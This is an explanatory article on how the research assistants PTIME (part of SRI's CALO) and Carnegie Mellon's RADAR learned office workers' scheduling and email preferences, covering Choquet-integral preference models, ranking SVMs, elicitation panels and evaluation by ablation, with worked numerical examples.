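# Learning personal scheduling and email preferences in CALO's PTIME and CMU's RADAR

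## What were PTIME and RADAR, and what were they meant to learn?

PTIME (Personalized Time Manager) and RADAR (Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning) were experimental software assistants for office workers that researchers in the United States built in the 2000s. PTIME arranged meetings and managed a calendar. RADAR read its user's email, picked out messages that called for action, and helped the user act on them. Both came from one research programme, which required them to improve through ordinary use.

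DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded both projects. In July 2003 it announced PAL, a programme to develop an assistant that learns, and two contracts under it (DARPA, 2003). Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh received $7 million for the first phase of RADAR. SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, received $22 million for the first phase of CALO, a much broader assistant named after a Latin word for a soldier's helper. PTIME was the part of CALO that dealt with time. The two projects were not wholly separate, since Carnegie Mellon was also a subcontractor on CALO, and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning* lists SRI as the leader of RADAR.

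Despite the military sponsor, the intended user was a fairly ordinary office worker. DARPA's announcement describes RADAR as a way to help busy managers with their email, meetings, office space, websites and quarterly reports. *An Intelligent Personal Assistant for Task and Time Management* (Myers, Berry and colleagues, 2007) describes a "busy knowledge worker" who needs relief from routine tasks and a safeguard against the oversights that come with overload.

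### Learning in the wild

RADAR's researchers wanted the program to do what they called "learning in the wild". Freed, Carbonell and colleagues define this in *RADAR*, their 2008 overview of the project, as learning from passive observation or from natural interaction with the user. The program learns from what the user does as she works and from her answers to occasional questions. No expert tunes the program for her, and she needs no special training to use it.

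*The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) illustrates what counts as learning in the wild with a program that needs to know the sizes of rooms on a campus. The program is learning in the wild if it computes that the capacity of a particular room is important and asks the user, who looks the number up and types it in. Copying all the building specifications into the program at once does not count. This rule restricts how a program gets its information but not what the information is about, so a program could fully satisfy it without learning anything about its user's tastes.

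Both teams also wanted their systems to learn users' preferences. Scott Fahlman, one of RADAR's principal investigators, said in Carnegie Mellon News' *Developing a Cognitive Assistant for the Workplace* that the system had to understand its user's preferences and how they change. In a 2005 design paper, *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues at SRI planned for PTIME to learn preferences unobtrusively, partly by monitoring the user's decisions and partly by taking advice, such as a rule against meetings just before lunch. Besides preferred times, PTIME was to learn which conditions of a request its user would give up most readily, when and how she liked reminders, and which decisions it could make without her. The SRI team hoped that users who saw PTIME get their preferences right would gradually let it do more on its own.

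### A full calendar and a full inbox

*A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* (Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, 2007) describes an office worker, Alice, who wants to meet Bob and Chris for 90 minutes next Tuesday afternoon, when the three have no free 90-minute slot in common. Her request is over-constrained, meaning that no slot satisfies all its conditions, so she has to relax one. She could cut the meeting to 60 minutes and keep the afternoon, or keep the 90 minutes and move to Tuesday morning. Some people would take the shorter meeting, but Alice prefers the morning, which the three calendars don't show.

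There are usually more ways out than two. In a sample dialogue from the 2005 design paper, PTIME offers a user called Helen a group meeting without Bob, a meeting that overlaps a seminar, a meeting that puts her report deadline at risk, and one that displaces an appointment with her boss. A program can find such options by searching calendars. To put them in a useful order it needs to know how much this user minds a missing colleague compared with a missed seminar. (Helen turns out not to mind some overlaps, and asks for more options of that kind.)

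PTIME's developers thought earlier scheduling tools had so few users because they neglected this personal side and took too much control over an important part of people's working lives. The 2005 paper explains the second problem in terms of what it calls closed systems, which impose one way of arranging meetings on everybody and keep one complete calendar for the whole group. These systems are easier to program because everyone's availability is always known and everyone's preferences can be put on a common scale. But few people work in an organisation that is closed in this way, and people want to keep control of their own calendars. The Calendar Apprentice had already learned its user's scheduling preferences in 1994. PTIME was to combine such learning with a proper search for options and leave the final choice to the user.

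If the same Alice were also responsible for her department's meeting rooms and website, her inbox might contain messages like those Freed and colleagues use as illustrations. One announces the day and time that corporate visitors will arrive. It may not mention a room, but it implies that Alice has the task of reserving a conference room from shortly after their arrival. Another asks for a change to John Doe's phone number on the web, so Alice has to choose the right form, find his record, type the new number and submit it. Other messages require no action from her.

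To help Alice, RADAR has to detect that a message contains a task, identify the type of task, fill in the form, and suggest which of the waiting tasks she should do next. Little of this concerns what Alice likes. Freed and colleagues hold that the program must learn separately for each user what counts as a task, because a colleague who only plans to attend the visitors' meeting can read the same announcement and have no room to book. But Alice and her colleague differ here in their responsibilities, since anybody in Alice's job would have to book that room.

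### A job, people in general, and a person

An assistant can learn about Alice's job, how people generally behave, or what Alice in particular prefers. These are easy to confuse because all three make the assistant more useful to her.

Knowledge of a job includes how many people each room holds, which form changes a phone number, and in what order a competent organiser works through a crisis. One part of RADAR learned task orderings from the actions of expert users, then suggested them to the current user.

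Some regularities apply to people in general, not just to one user. RADAR tried to issue its reminders between tasks, because people tolerate interruptions best then. A scheduling program might similarly learn that hardly anybody wants a meeting at eight in the evening, which would improve its suggestions to Alice and nearly everyone else.

Alice's willingness to give up the afternoon to keep her full 90 minutes is a personal preference. If she left and a man called Daniel took over her post, the room capacities and the advice about evenings would still be right. But the ranking that suited Alice might be wrong, because Daniel takes his children to school and would much rather have a short meeting after lunch. If Alice moved to a different post, her liking for long morning meetings might well go with her, but the web forms would not.

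In real cases, though, a single choice can fit all three readings. When Alice picks Tuesday morning, she may dislike short meetings, or most people may prefer moving a meeting to losing a third of it, or the meeting may be a budget review, which her department never does in under 90 minutes. A program that watches only Alice in only one job may predict her next choice well without anyone being able to tell which of these it has learned. To find out, someone has to compare her with other people who face the same options, or watch her in other work.

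### Asking, watching and comparing

The part of a scheduling assistant that holds what one person wants is a preference model: a function that scores options for that person, so that higher scores stand for options she likes better. Call Alice's function *f*. The scores need not measure how strongly she feels. If the program only has to rank options, it is enough that

*f*(90 minutes, Tuesday morning) > *f*(60 minutes, Tuesday afternoon).

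The obvious way to find *f* is to ask her, which is called elicitation. She might state a general rule ("overlaps matter more to me than duration") or compare two examples. Elicitation gives the program information to use from its first day, but Berry and colleagues list several problems with it. People often will not take the time to enter their preferences, do not know them, or cannot express them in the program's terms. The questions can also change people's answers, and may even create preferences they did not have before.

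The alternative is to infer *f* from what Alice does anyway. Yorke-Smith (2018), one of PTIME's developers, reports in the retrospective *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* that the program typically displayed ten candidate schedules and updated its model by contrasting the one the user selected with those she did not. Each contrast is a pairwise comparison, a training example in which a person preferred one option to another. One selection from ten therefore supplies up to nine comparisons with no extra effort from Alice. However, it does not show how she would rank the other nine, and she may have found one of them nearly as good as her choice and another absurd. It also does not show whether she read all ten.

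What Alice can teach the program also depends on which options it shows her. If all ten are in the morning, her choice can't reveal how she feels about afternoons. Active learning means choosing what to show or ask so that the answer teaches the learner more. The question about the room's capacity was one example, and adding an afternoon option to a list of mornings is another. The 2005 design paper called for every set of options to contain the most desirable schedule, some that differed from it in kind, and some promise of future learning. These aims can conflict, since an informative option may be of no use to Alice in arranging her meeting.

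### Measuring what a program has learned

Email needs a different yardstick, because there the program is mostly right or wrong about a fact. Take task detection, the decision whether an email contains a task, and of which type. Suppose that 20 of Alice's 100 messages call for a room booking. The program flags 25 messages, and 15 of those really do call for one. Its precision, the share of its detections that are right, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of the real cases that it found, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

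F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67.

Accuracy alone would overstate how useful the program was. It made 15 mistakes in 100 messages (ten false alarms and five misses), so it was right 85 per cent of the time. But a program that never flagged anything would be useless to Alice and still be right 80 per cent of the time.

F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a user may value one more than the other. Freed and colleagues deliberately favoured precision for RADAR's form-filling component. If the program misses a request, the user fills in the form by hand, as she would have done without an assistant. If it fills in the form wrongly, she has to repair it, which takes far more work than approving a correct one.

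None of these figures shows whether learning was responsible for the result, since programmers can also build in competence by hand. To find out, researchers use an ablation, in which they compare the system with a copy that lacks one part, here the learning. Steinfeld and colleagues gave some test subjects Radar with learning and others Radar without it. Both versions contained any knowledge that programmers had put in directly, so a difference in performance between the two groups would be due to learning in the wild. A third group used conventional office software such as Outlook and Excel, which let the researchers estimate the benefit of Radar as a whole, with or without learning. SRI's side of the programme also used ablation in its yearly CALO Test.

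An ablation of this sort measures how much the learning helped, but it does not distinguish among facts about a job, habits of people in general and preferences of one person. That distinction matters a great deal for RADAR, because junior members of the project team trained the program and outside recruits then used it in the test. Anything RADAR had learned before the test therefore came from people other than its test users.

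## How did PTIME represent a user's scheduling preferences?

PTIME could learn how much a user minds a shorter meeting only if its developers had already included length in the user's scoring function. They also had to choose a formula for combining length with the user's other preferences. The SRI team tried two designs. The first scored only days and times and added up the points. Its replacement, described in Berry and colleagues' 2007 paper on over-constrained requests, scored seven aspects of a meeting and let pairs of them affect each other.

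### What people took into account

To find out what such a function should contain, the team interviewed managers, administrative staff and researchers at SRI. They asked how people liked to arrange their meetings and free time. They also asked what people did when two commitments clashed, to learn what trade-offs they would make. For a week, the participants also recorded their schedules, the meeting requests they made and received, and how they settled on times with others.

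Each person considered only a handful of factors, but nearly all of them came from a common list. Berry and colleagues group the factors under seven headings: the importance of the meeting (and of the person to the meeting), its urgency, its interest, relationships with the host and other participants, perturbation (the effect on other meetings), stability (often how many times the meeting had already moved), and preferences, both one's own and other people's. The relative importance of these factors varied considerably from person to person.

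If that is right, people in an office consider the same factors but weight them differently, so programmers can fix the list of factors once and leave the program to learn each user's weights. The evidence is fairly slight, though. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor any individual's weights, so "considerably" is the only indication of how much the weights varied. Everyone in the study also worked for the same research institute, and another workplace, such as a hospital, might need a different list.

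The participants also named likes and dislikes. Some were about single meetings, such as a favourite time of day. Others were about the whole calendar, including how crowded a day was, how many meetings it held, and whether the free time came in usable blocks. When a request could not be met in full, people differed over whether to stay close to the requested time, keep the requested length, or ensure that the most important attendees could come. Some had standing rules, such as no meetings on Friday afternoons because of childcare, or no late meetings on carpool days.

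### Adding up points for times

PTIME's earlier model handled under-constrained requests, which many slots fully satisfy. Each feature of an option, such as a morning start, was either present or absent, and the model scored the option by adding the weights of the features present. If Alice's weights were 3 for Tuesday and 2 for a morning start, a Tuesday morning would score 5 and a Tuesday afternoon 3. With this weighted sum, a program could search for high-scoring schedules fairly easily, and existing machine-learning methods worked well for adjusting the weights.

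The model was much less useful for over-constrained requests because it scored options only by time. It would give the same score to two options at ten on Tuesday, one with Bob and one without him, although Bob's absence may be the only thing Alice cares about. This hardly matters when slots are plentiful, because every option includes Bob.

Berry and colleagues acknowledge that they could in principle have repaired that defect by adding features to the old model for how well an option met each condition of the request. But a sum would still treat each condition separately. Bob's absence would lower an option's score by the same amount whether the meeting lasted 90 minutes or 20, and whether or not the hour suited everybody else. The team concluded from its own interviews and earlier research that how much one aspect matters to people can depend on another, which a sum cannot express with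 any choice of weights.

### The seven criteria

The new model scored each option on seven criteria, a criterion being one aspect of a meeting option:

1. the time window in which the new meeting falls;
2. its duration;
3. overlaps and conflicts with existing meetings, and any order in which meetings have to happen;
4. its location;
5. its participants;
6. changes to the time or duration of existing meetings;
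7. the preferences of the other people in the new meeting, or in any existing meeting that has to move.

The team chose these partly from the interviews and partly from earlier research on scheduling. It kept to events, people and calendars, which users already understand, so that users could state their preferences and PTIME could explain its suggestions in the same terms. Both the interviews and earlier studies had shown that people want to see a scheduling program's reasoning even when they trust its decisions.

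The criteria only partly match the factors from the interviews. Importance and interest, for example, have no criterion of their own, probably because they do not distinguish between the options for a single request. A budget review is as important at ten as it is at four. They could still change the trade-offs, however. Alice might accept an overlap for an important meeting but refuse it for a trivial one, and the seven criteria cannot represent that difference.

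Overlaps are also hard to score, because people double-book for different reasons. *On Scheduling Events and Tasks by an Intelligent Calendar Assistant* (Refanidis and Yorke-Smith, 2009) lists several in its discussion of Emma, a related event scheduler from SRI. Someone may join a videoconference while sitting in another meeting, or enter two events and decide later which to attend. She may also block out an afternoon to stop colleagues from filling it, then put her own meetings there. This last kind of overlap causes no problem, but a single score for overlaps can't distinguish it from a real conflict unless the program knows why the afternoon was blocked out. Emma allowed overlapping events and left the decision to the user, though it ranked schedules with many overlaps lower.

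The seventh criterion makes other people's wishes one ingredient of the organiser's own score. Several earlier systems had instead looked for the best result for the whole group, by means of simulated markets, game theory or a shared scoring function. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2006), in *Multi-Criteria Evaluation in User-Centric Distributed Scheduling Agents*, argue that these methods do not suit an open setting in which each program works for its own user. Their agent tries to do the best for that user, and counts the benefit of cooperating with others as part of what is good for her. The weight of Bob's and Chris's preferences in Alice's ranking is therefore a fact about Alice. An organiser who did not care about her colleagues' convenience would, if the model was accurate, get a ranking that ignored it. (They could still decline the invitation.)

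### Letting two criteria interact

To combine the criteria, PTIME first has to put them on a common scale. Let *z*ᵢ be an option's score on criterion *i*, from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for full satisfaction. A weighted sum would multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The SRI team used a Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that, unlike a weighted sum, lets criteria interact. They chose the "2-order" version, which covers interactions between pairs:

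*F* = Σ *a*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *a*ᵢⱼ min(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

The left-hand sum is an ordinary weighted sum over the criteria, with each *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The right-hand sum adds, for every pair of criteria, the lower of the two scores multiplied by *a*ᵢⱼ, which lies between −1 and 1.

If *a*ᵢⱼ is positive, the two criteria are complementary, and an option earns extra points only to the extent that it does well on both. A negative *a*ᵢⱼ makes them substitutes. The formula subtracts more points as the lower score rises, so an option that already does well on one criterion gains less by doing well on the other. If every *a*ᵢⱼ is zero, the criteria don't interact and the score is just the weighted sum.

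Suppose that Bob wants to arrange a 90-minute meeting and that PTIME finds three ways to relax his request. Option A is at the perfect time but much too short. B has the full length at a bad time. C is a compromise, slightly short and at a tolerable hour. Let their (time, duration) scores be A (1.0, 0.5), B (0.4, 1.0) and C (0.7, 0.7), and suppose that the options are equal in every other respect. Bob hates to have anything go badly wrong with a meeting, so his coefficients are 0.2 for time, 0.2 for duration and 0.6 for their interaction. Then

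- *F*(A) = 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60
- *F*(B) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52
- *F*(C) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.70

and the compromise wins. It is worth checking that a weighted sum could not have produced this ranking with better weights. Call the weights *w*ₜ for time and *w*d for duration, and let neither be negative, since a negative weight would mean that Bob preferred worse times or worse durations. For C to beat A,

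0.7*w*ₜ + 0.7*w*d > 1.0*w*ₜ + 0.5*w*d, which simplifies to *w*d > 1.5*w*ₜ.

For C to beat B,

0.7*w*ₜ + 0.7*w*d > 0.4*w*ₜ + 1.0*w*d, which simplifies to *w*ₜ > *w*d.

So for C to come first, duration would have to weigh more than one and a half times as much as time, and also less than time, which is impossible. The average of A and B has a time score of 0.7 and a duration score of 0.75, which is as good as C on time and better on duration. A weighted sum therefore can't give C more than the average of A's and B's totals, so at least one of the two must score at least as high as C. A program that used a weighted sum of these scores could never learn to put C first, no matter how many times Bob chose a compromise.

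The same formula can describe other people's preferences with different coefficients. The table compares Bob with someone for whom time and duration are substitutes (0.8 for each criterion and −0.6 for the interaction), and with a plain average.

| Option | Time | Duration | Bob (interaction +0.6) | Plain average (no interaction) | Substitutes (interaction −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
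| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The person in the last column is happy if one thing goes really well, and puts Bob's favourite last.

Berry and colleagues describe *a*ᵢ as the relative importance of a criterion, but Bob's 0.2 for time understates how much time matters to him, because time also affects his score through the interaction. Option B's weak point is time, and the interaction accounts for most of the score it loses as a result.

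With *n* criteria, the model needs *n* weights and one coefficient for each pair, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2 in all, which is 28 for seven criteria. Allowing interactions among three criteria as well would raise the count to 63, and the unrestricted Choquet integral, which allows interactions among any number of criteria, needs 2ⁿ coefficients, or 128. Because every coefficient must be learned for each user, a more expressive model needs more examples and tends to overfit, which means that it fits accidents of the few choices available. But if the model is too crude, it cannot separate options that the user sees as clearly different.

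The team called its decision to model only pairwise interactions a hypothesis. It cited as support practical applications of the Choquet integral, where pairs had usually been enough, and its own later interviews, in which users' accounts suggested that the model could express what they wanted for ordinary office meetings. Neither tested the hypothesis directly, which would require checking whether the 28-coefficient model fitted real users' rankings of real options better than a seven-weight sum, and whether it fitted them worse than a model with three-way interactions.

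### From statements to coefficients

Few people could state their interaction coefficient for location and participants, so PTIME had users describe their preferences roughly and calculated the numbers from those descriptions. When a user first ran the program, it showed a series of panels where she could describe her general preferences. On one panel she sorted the criteria into four groups by importance. She could move back and forth between the panels and skip any of them.

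The program translated her answers into statements about the criteria, then turned the statements into coefficients by solving a linear program. This is a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities and are the best by some linear measure. If Alice says that participants matter more to her than location, for instance, the inequality is

*a*(participants) ≥ *a*(location) + δ,

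where δ is a small margin that rules out a tie. The method can also use a judgement about examples. Suppose that Bob says he likes C better than A. Once the options' scores are in the formula, only the coefficients are unknown, and his remark becomes

0.2*a*(duration) + 0.2*a*(time, duration) ≥ 0.3*a*(time) + δ.

His coefficients of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 satisfy this for any δ up to 0.10. Many other sets of coefficients also satisfy it, because a single remark rules out only some of the possibilities.

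Although the method allows for both kinds of statement, the SRI team asked only about criteria. They thought invented examples would be hard for the user to judge, because she would have to take in several people's calendars and wishes before choosing an option. Real requests would later supply examples whose circumstances she already knew, and PTIME would use her choices to correct the coefficients. A short set of panels also let people start using the program at once. Emma took much the same approach. According to Refanidis and Yorke-Smith, its users marked the hours of the week they liked and disliked, said whether they minded events at lunchtime, and rated eight factors against one another. The program then refined these ratings based on their choices.

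It is less clear that the panels could supply the interactions. Berry and colleagues took the grouping of the criteria as evidence about the individual weights, and the relative positions of two criteria as evidence about the trade-off between them. But placing duration just above location shows only which matters more to a user, not whether a good location makes up for a short meeting or whether she needs both, which the sign of *a*ᵢⱼ is supposed to record. The team seems to have recognized this problem, since it was looking into more direct, but more laborious, ways of asking about complements and substitutes.

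Sometimes no coefficients fit everything the user has said. If Alice's answers imply that participants matter more than duration, duration more than location, and location more than participants, the inequalities contradict one another and the linear program has no solution. PTIME then weakened or removed conflicting statements step by step until a solution existed. It did this without consulting Alice, because the team judged that the confusion of being asked would probably outweigh any benefit. However, PTIME might have dropped the statement that mattered most to her. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) takes the opposite approach for programs that recommend products. It treats revising preferences as the user's task and offers guidelines for interfaces that help her do it.

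A user who skipped every panel got equal weights of 1/7 and no interactions, so her model was the average of the seven scores. For Bob's three options, this default would have ranked A first.

Like any method of elicitation, the panels risked creating the preferences they were meant to record. Berry and colleagues give the example of forms, where people feel they ought to fill in a field simply because it is there. Someone with no view about a meeting's location may therefore express one, and the program will treat it like her firmest conviction. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* likewise holds that how people are asked influences how they construct their preferences, and concludes that an interface should actively support them in doing so. On this view, Alice may have no finished ranking of the seven criteria for the panels to copy. None of this shows how large the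 effect was for PTIME's panels, but it is a reason to treat the first set of coefficients as provisional. PTIME did so, and in the team's early trials the coefficients corresponded only weakly to users' "true" preferences.

Users also stated preferences specific to each meeting request. Alice could type "tues afternoon", "prefer 3pm" or a note that Bob was optional, and PTIME would treat these as soft constraints, which an option can satisfy to a degree. The program accepted a restricted form of English, displayed example lines, and listed the preferences it had extracted. Users could switch to a form if they preferred. PTIME did not support very detailed preferences, such as late between ten and eleven or else as soon as possible after noon. Early user studies had indicated that people seldom make such requests, and the team thought it better for users to apply such preferences themselves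 when they saw the options.

### How search limited the model

To be useful to Alice, PTIME had to find high-scoring schedules while she waited. It first linked each condition of a request to one or more criteria. For example, a range of acceptable lengths counted towards duration, and the rule that nobody can attend two meetings at once counted towards overlaps. PTIME then searched for the times, lengths and other details that gave the highest value of *F*.

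There are far too many combinations to score them all, so the program used branch and bound, which builds a schedule one decision at a time and keeps track of the best complete schedule so far. At each step it calculates the highest score that the unfinished schedule could still reach, and abandons that schedule if the result is lower than the best score so far. If the search has already found Bob's option C, which scores 0.70, and is considering an hour whose time score is 0.4, even a perfect duration would bring the total only to 0.52. The program can therefore reject that hour without trying any meeting lengths.

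The SRI team built on a fast existing solver. Moffitt and Pollack, in *Temporal Preference Optimization as Weighted Constraint Satisfaction*, report that their implementation consistently beat an earlier type of solver by orders of magnitude. But solvers of this kind added up simple values for how well a schedule met each condition. They did not represent broader criteria such as "participants", or interactions between them, so PTIME needed extra rules for calculating the bounds. Berry and colleagues considered the full Choquet integral extremely challenging to search with. The program would have had to process up to 128 terms at every step, and good rules for abandoning unpromising schedules would have been hard to devise. With 28 terms, the search was acceptably fast on real meeting requests, though the team thought it could be improved.

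Search also determined which criteria went into the model. The team wanted to include stability, meaning how well a schedule would withstand new meetings and meetings that run late, and perturbation, meaning how much a schedule disturbs the existing one. Interview participants had named very similar factors. But both depend on an entire schedule. Whether Tuesday can absorb a meeting that overruns, for example, depends on the gaps between all of Tuesday's meetings, so the program can't work it out by adding up how well each separate condition is met. The team left both out, though the sixth criterion is a narrower form of perturbation that registers changes to the time or length of existing meetings. The model also has no criterion for crowded or fragmented days, which participants had mentioned and which depend on the whole calendar in the same way.

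An under-constrained request doesn't need the 28-coefficient model, because there is little to trade off when every option keeps the meeting at full length and includes all the participants. The team was therefore considering returning to a weighted sum for these requests, since it would be easier to fill in and refine, and keeping the 28-coefficient model for the hard ones.

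## How did PTIME learn from the meeting options a user chose?

PTIME learned from the choice its user had to make anyway among the meeting options on the screen. Its developers had to decide how to turn that choice into weights and which options to offer her.

### From a request to new weights

Berry and colleagues describe a loop that started with the coefficients supplied by the panels. Alice typed a request, and PTIME searched for schedules that scored well and showed her a few. After she chose one, the learning module revised her coefficients, and PTIME used the new ones for her next request.

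Every option that relaxed the request came with a short, plain-language summary of what it relaxed. The summary helped Alice choose, and it also mattered for learning, because if she picked a slot without noticing that Bob couldn't attend, PTIME would treat her choice as evidence that she could do without him.

Alice could also reject every option and revise her request, either because none suited her or because seeing them had given her a better idea. The learner gained nothing from this, even though she had expressed an opinion about the whole set, because its training examples were pairwise comparisons drawn only from selections, and each comparison needed a preferred option.

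PTIME could probably have learned faster by asking Alice whether she would rather meet without Bob or shorten the meeting by half an hour. The SRI team decided against such questions because interrupting users to help the system learn would be disruptive. They held that a deployed system had to learn entirely from the user's natural interaction with it, which in PTIME meant the options she selected. RADAR's "learning in the wild" was less strict and allowed occasional questions.

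### Turning a choice into weights

Choosing one of *k* options yields *k* − 1 pairwise comparisons, out of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. With ten options, the choice shows the user's preference in nine of the 45 pairs but not in the other 36.

PTIME's first preference learner, PLIANT, used such comparisons to learn users' time preferences. Berry and colleagues write in their 2005 design paper that it scored schedules on features such as the day of the week, the start time and how fragmented the schedule was. It weighted these features with a ranking SVM, a support vector machine trained on pairwise comparisons to score preferred options highest. The team took the method from research on search engines, where it learned from people's clicks on search results rather than from choices like Alice's.

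Let *x* be the list of an option's feature values and *w* the list of weights, so that the weighted sum *w*·*x* is the option's score. Suppose that Alice chose option *c* when option *o* was also on display. Her weights should then give *c* the higher score, and the ranking SVM asks for slightly more than that:

*w*·(*x*_c − *x*_o) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

The 1 is a margin, which means that the chosen option should win clearly. The slack, ξ, is the amount by which a comparison falls short of the margin. There is one such constraint for each comparison, and the method looks for the weights that minimise

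½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ ξ,

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and *C* sets how heavily the shortfalls count. The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, any weights that ranked the options correctly could meet the margin if they were multiplied by a large enough number, so the margin would mean nothing. It also leaves a feature with a weight of zero if no comparison involves it.

Take a model with only two features, whether a meeting is on Tuesday (rather than Wednesday) and whether it is in the morning. PTIME offers Alice Tuesday morning (1, 1), Tuesday afternoon (1, 0) and Wednesday morning (0, 1), and she chooses Tuesday morning. The two comparisons are

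- Tuesday morning − Tuesday afternoon = (0, 1), so *w*(morning) ≥ 1
- Tuesday morning − Wednesday morning = (1, 0), so *w*(Tuesday) ≥ 1

if there is no slack. The smallest weights that satisfy both are 1 and 1. Tuesday morning now scores 2 and the other two options score 1 each. The model also gives Wednesday afternoon, which Alice never saw, a score of 0.

The following week Tuesday morning is full. PTIME offers Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning, which the model scores equally, and Alice takes Wednesday morning. The difference is (−1, 1), which adds the constraint

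*w*(morning) − *w*(Tuesday) ≥ 1.

The smallest weights are now 1 for Tuesday and 2 for the morning, so Wednesday morning scores 2 and Tuesday afternoon 1.

In the third week, Alice faces the same two options and takes Tuesday afternoon. No weights can satisfy both this comparison and the previous one, so the method needs slack. If *C* is at least 1, the best compromise is to return to weights of 1 and 1, as though the two choices had cancelled out. The calculation is the same whether Alice made a mistake in the third week, had a dentist's appointment on Wednesday, or no longer cared as much about mornings.

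### Learning the interactions

Replacing PLIANT's time features with the seven criteria gave the learner graded scores as input. It also meant the learner had to fit a Choquet integral, whereas a ranking SVM is designed to fit a weighted sum.

The Choquet integral is less of an obstacle than it looks. The interaction terms contain min(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ), which is not a weighted sum of the two scores. But the program knows both scores before it learns anything, so it can work out the minimum and treat it as one more feature. Let *Z* be the longer list that contains the seven scores followed by the minimum for each of the 21 pairs. The model is then

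*F* = *W*·*Z*,

an ordinary weighted sum of 28 features, and the same method can learn the weights *W*.

Bob's three options from the previous section show how this works. With time, duration and the lower of the two as features, they are A (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), B (0.4, 1.0, 0.4) and C (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Bob chooses C, the compromise, and the comparisons are

- C − A = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.2)
- C − B = (0.3, −0.3, 0.3)

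A ranking SVM that meets both margins in full gives weights of about −0.79 for time, −0.16 for duration and 3.97 for the interaction. These weights rank C first, but they are absurd, because the negative weight on time implies that when a meeting's time is already rated higher than its duration, Bob would prefer a worse time.

PTIME's learner had to keep to the limits of the Choquet model, which rule out the absurd solution because a single criterion's coefficient can't be negative. The smallest weights that meet both margins under this constraint are 0 for time, 0.83 for duration and 4.17 for the interaction. Dividing all three by 4.17 brings them within the upper limit of 1 without changing how they rank the options, and gives 0, 0.2 and 1. Option C then scores 0.84, while A and B score 0.60 each.

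Bob's actual coefficients were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the learned model misrepresents his preferences even though it correctly identifies his favourite option. If PTIME next found an option with C's duration score of 0.7 at the perfect time, Bob would prefer it to C, by 0.76 to 0.70. The learned model scores both at 0.84 because, after a single choice, it gives no weight to a better time unless the duration also improves. Further choices could correct this if they involved that trade-off.

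The learner also adjusted only how the criteria were combined. A separate function computed each criterion's score from more detailed features of the schedule, and in 2007 the team was still investigating how to learn those functions. The new learner could therefore pick up that Bob cared more about time than about duration. It could not learn that he had come to like early mornings, because that would change how times were scored, which the 28 coefficients did not control.

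The subtraction also limits what PTIME can learn, because any feature that all the options share cancels out. All the options for a budget review have the same subject, so the subject can't affect the learned weights. If Alice keeps to her department's 90 minutes for the review, the learner will give duration more weight in all her meetings, including a quick chat with Chris. To avoid this, the model would need features such as "short budget review" and enough of Alice's choices to learn a weight for each.

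### Combining statements with choices

PTIME now had two sets of coefficients for each user, one from the panels and one from her choices. Berry and colleagues combined them with the formula

*F*′(*Z*) = α*A*·*Z* + (1 − α)*W*·*Z*,

where *A* holds the coefficients from the panels, *W* holds the learned ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the program relies entirely on what the user said, and at α = 0 entirely on what she chose. The team's idea was to let α fall as she used the program, so that her choices gradually took over.

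Suppose Bob skipped the panels. With only two criteria, the default is a plain average, so *A* is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Let *W* = (0, 0.2, 1) be the coefficients learned from his one choice.

| α | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

C ranks first once α drops below about 0.83. Berry and colleagues do not say how quickly α falls. If it falls slowly, PTIME will keep recommending A to Bob for a while after he has shown that he prefers C, but if it falls quickly, one careless click can outweigh everything he said in the panels.

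Both sets of coefficients apply to the same 28 features, so the blend is itself a Choquet model with coefficients α*A* + (1 − α)*W*. PTIME could therefore search with it the same way as before.

Using one α for all 28 coefficients is less satisfactory. Suppose Alice says in the panels that location matters to her, but for the next few months every option she sees is in her own building. Her choices give no evidence about location, so the ranking SVM leaves the learned weight for location at zero. Once α falls to 0.2, the blend has cut her stated weight to a fifth, although she has done nothing to contradict it. A separate α for each coefficient would avoid this if it fell only when her choices involved that criterion.

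### Choosing which options to display

The search usually produced far more schedules than anyone would want to read. Berry and colleagues wanted to show few enough to avoid overwhelming the user, but enough to include an acceptable one. They put the highest-scoring schedules first and, because the model only approximated the user's preferences, added some that were qualitatively different.

The different options let Alice discover possibilities that the model had underrated, and they gave the learner better comparisons. In the two-feature example, Alice's weights after the second week were 1 for Tuesday and 2 for the morning. Suppose Tuesday is free at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:00. These are the best slots by her weights, and if the model is right, they are the most helpful to display. But all three have the features (1, 1), so every difference between them is (0, 0), and neither weight will change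 whichever she picks.

The program would probably learn little from adding a Wednesday afternoon option, because the model already scores Tuesday morning 3 points higher. If Alice passes over Wednesday afternoon as expected, that gap exceeds the required margin of 1 and the weights don't change. The program would learn something only if she chose it. The most useful comparisons tend to be between different kinds of options that the model scores almost equally, such as Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning in the second week, when either choice would have changed the weights.

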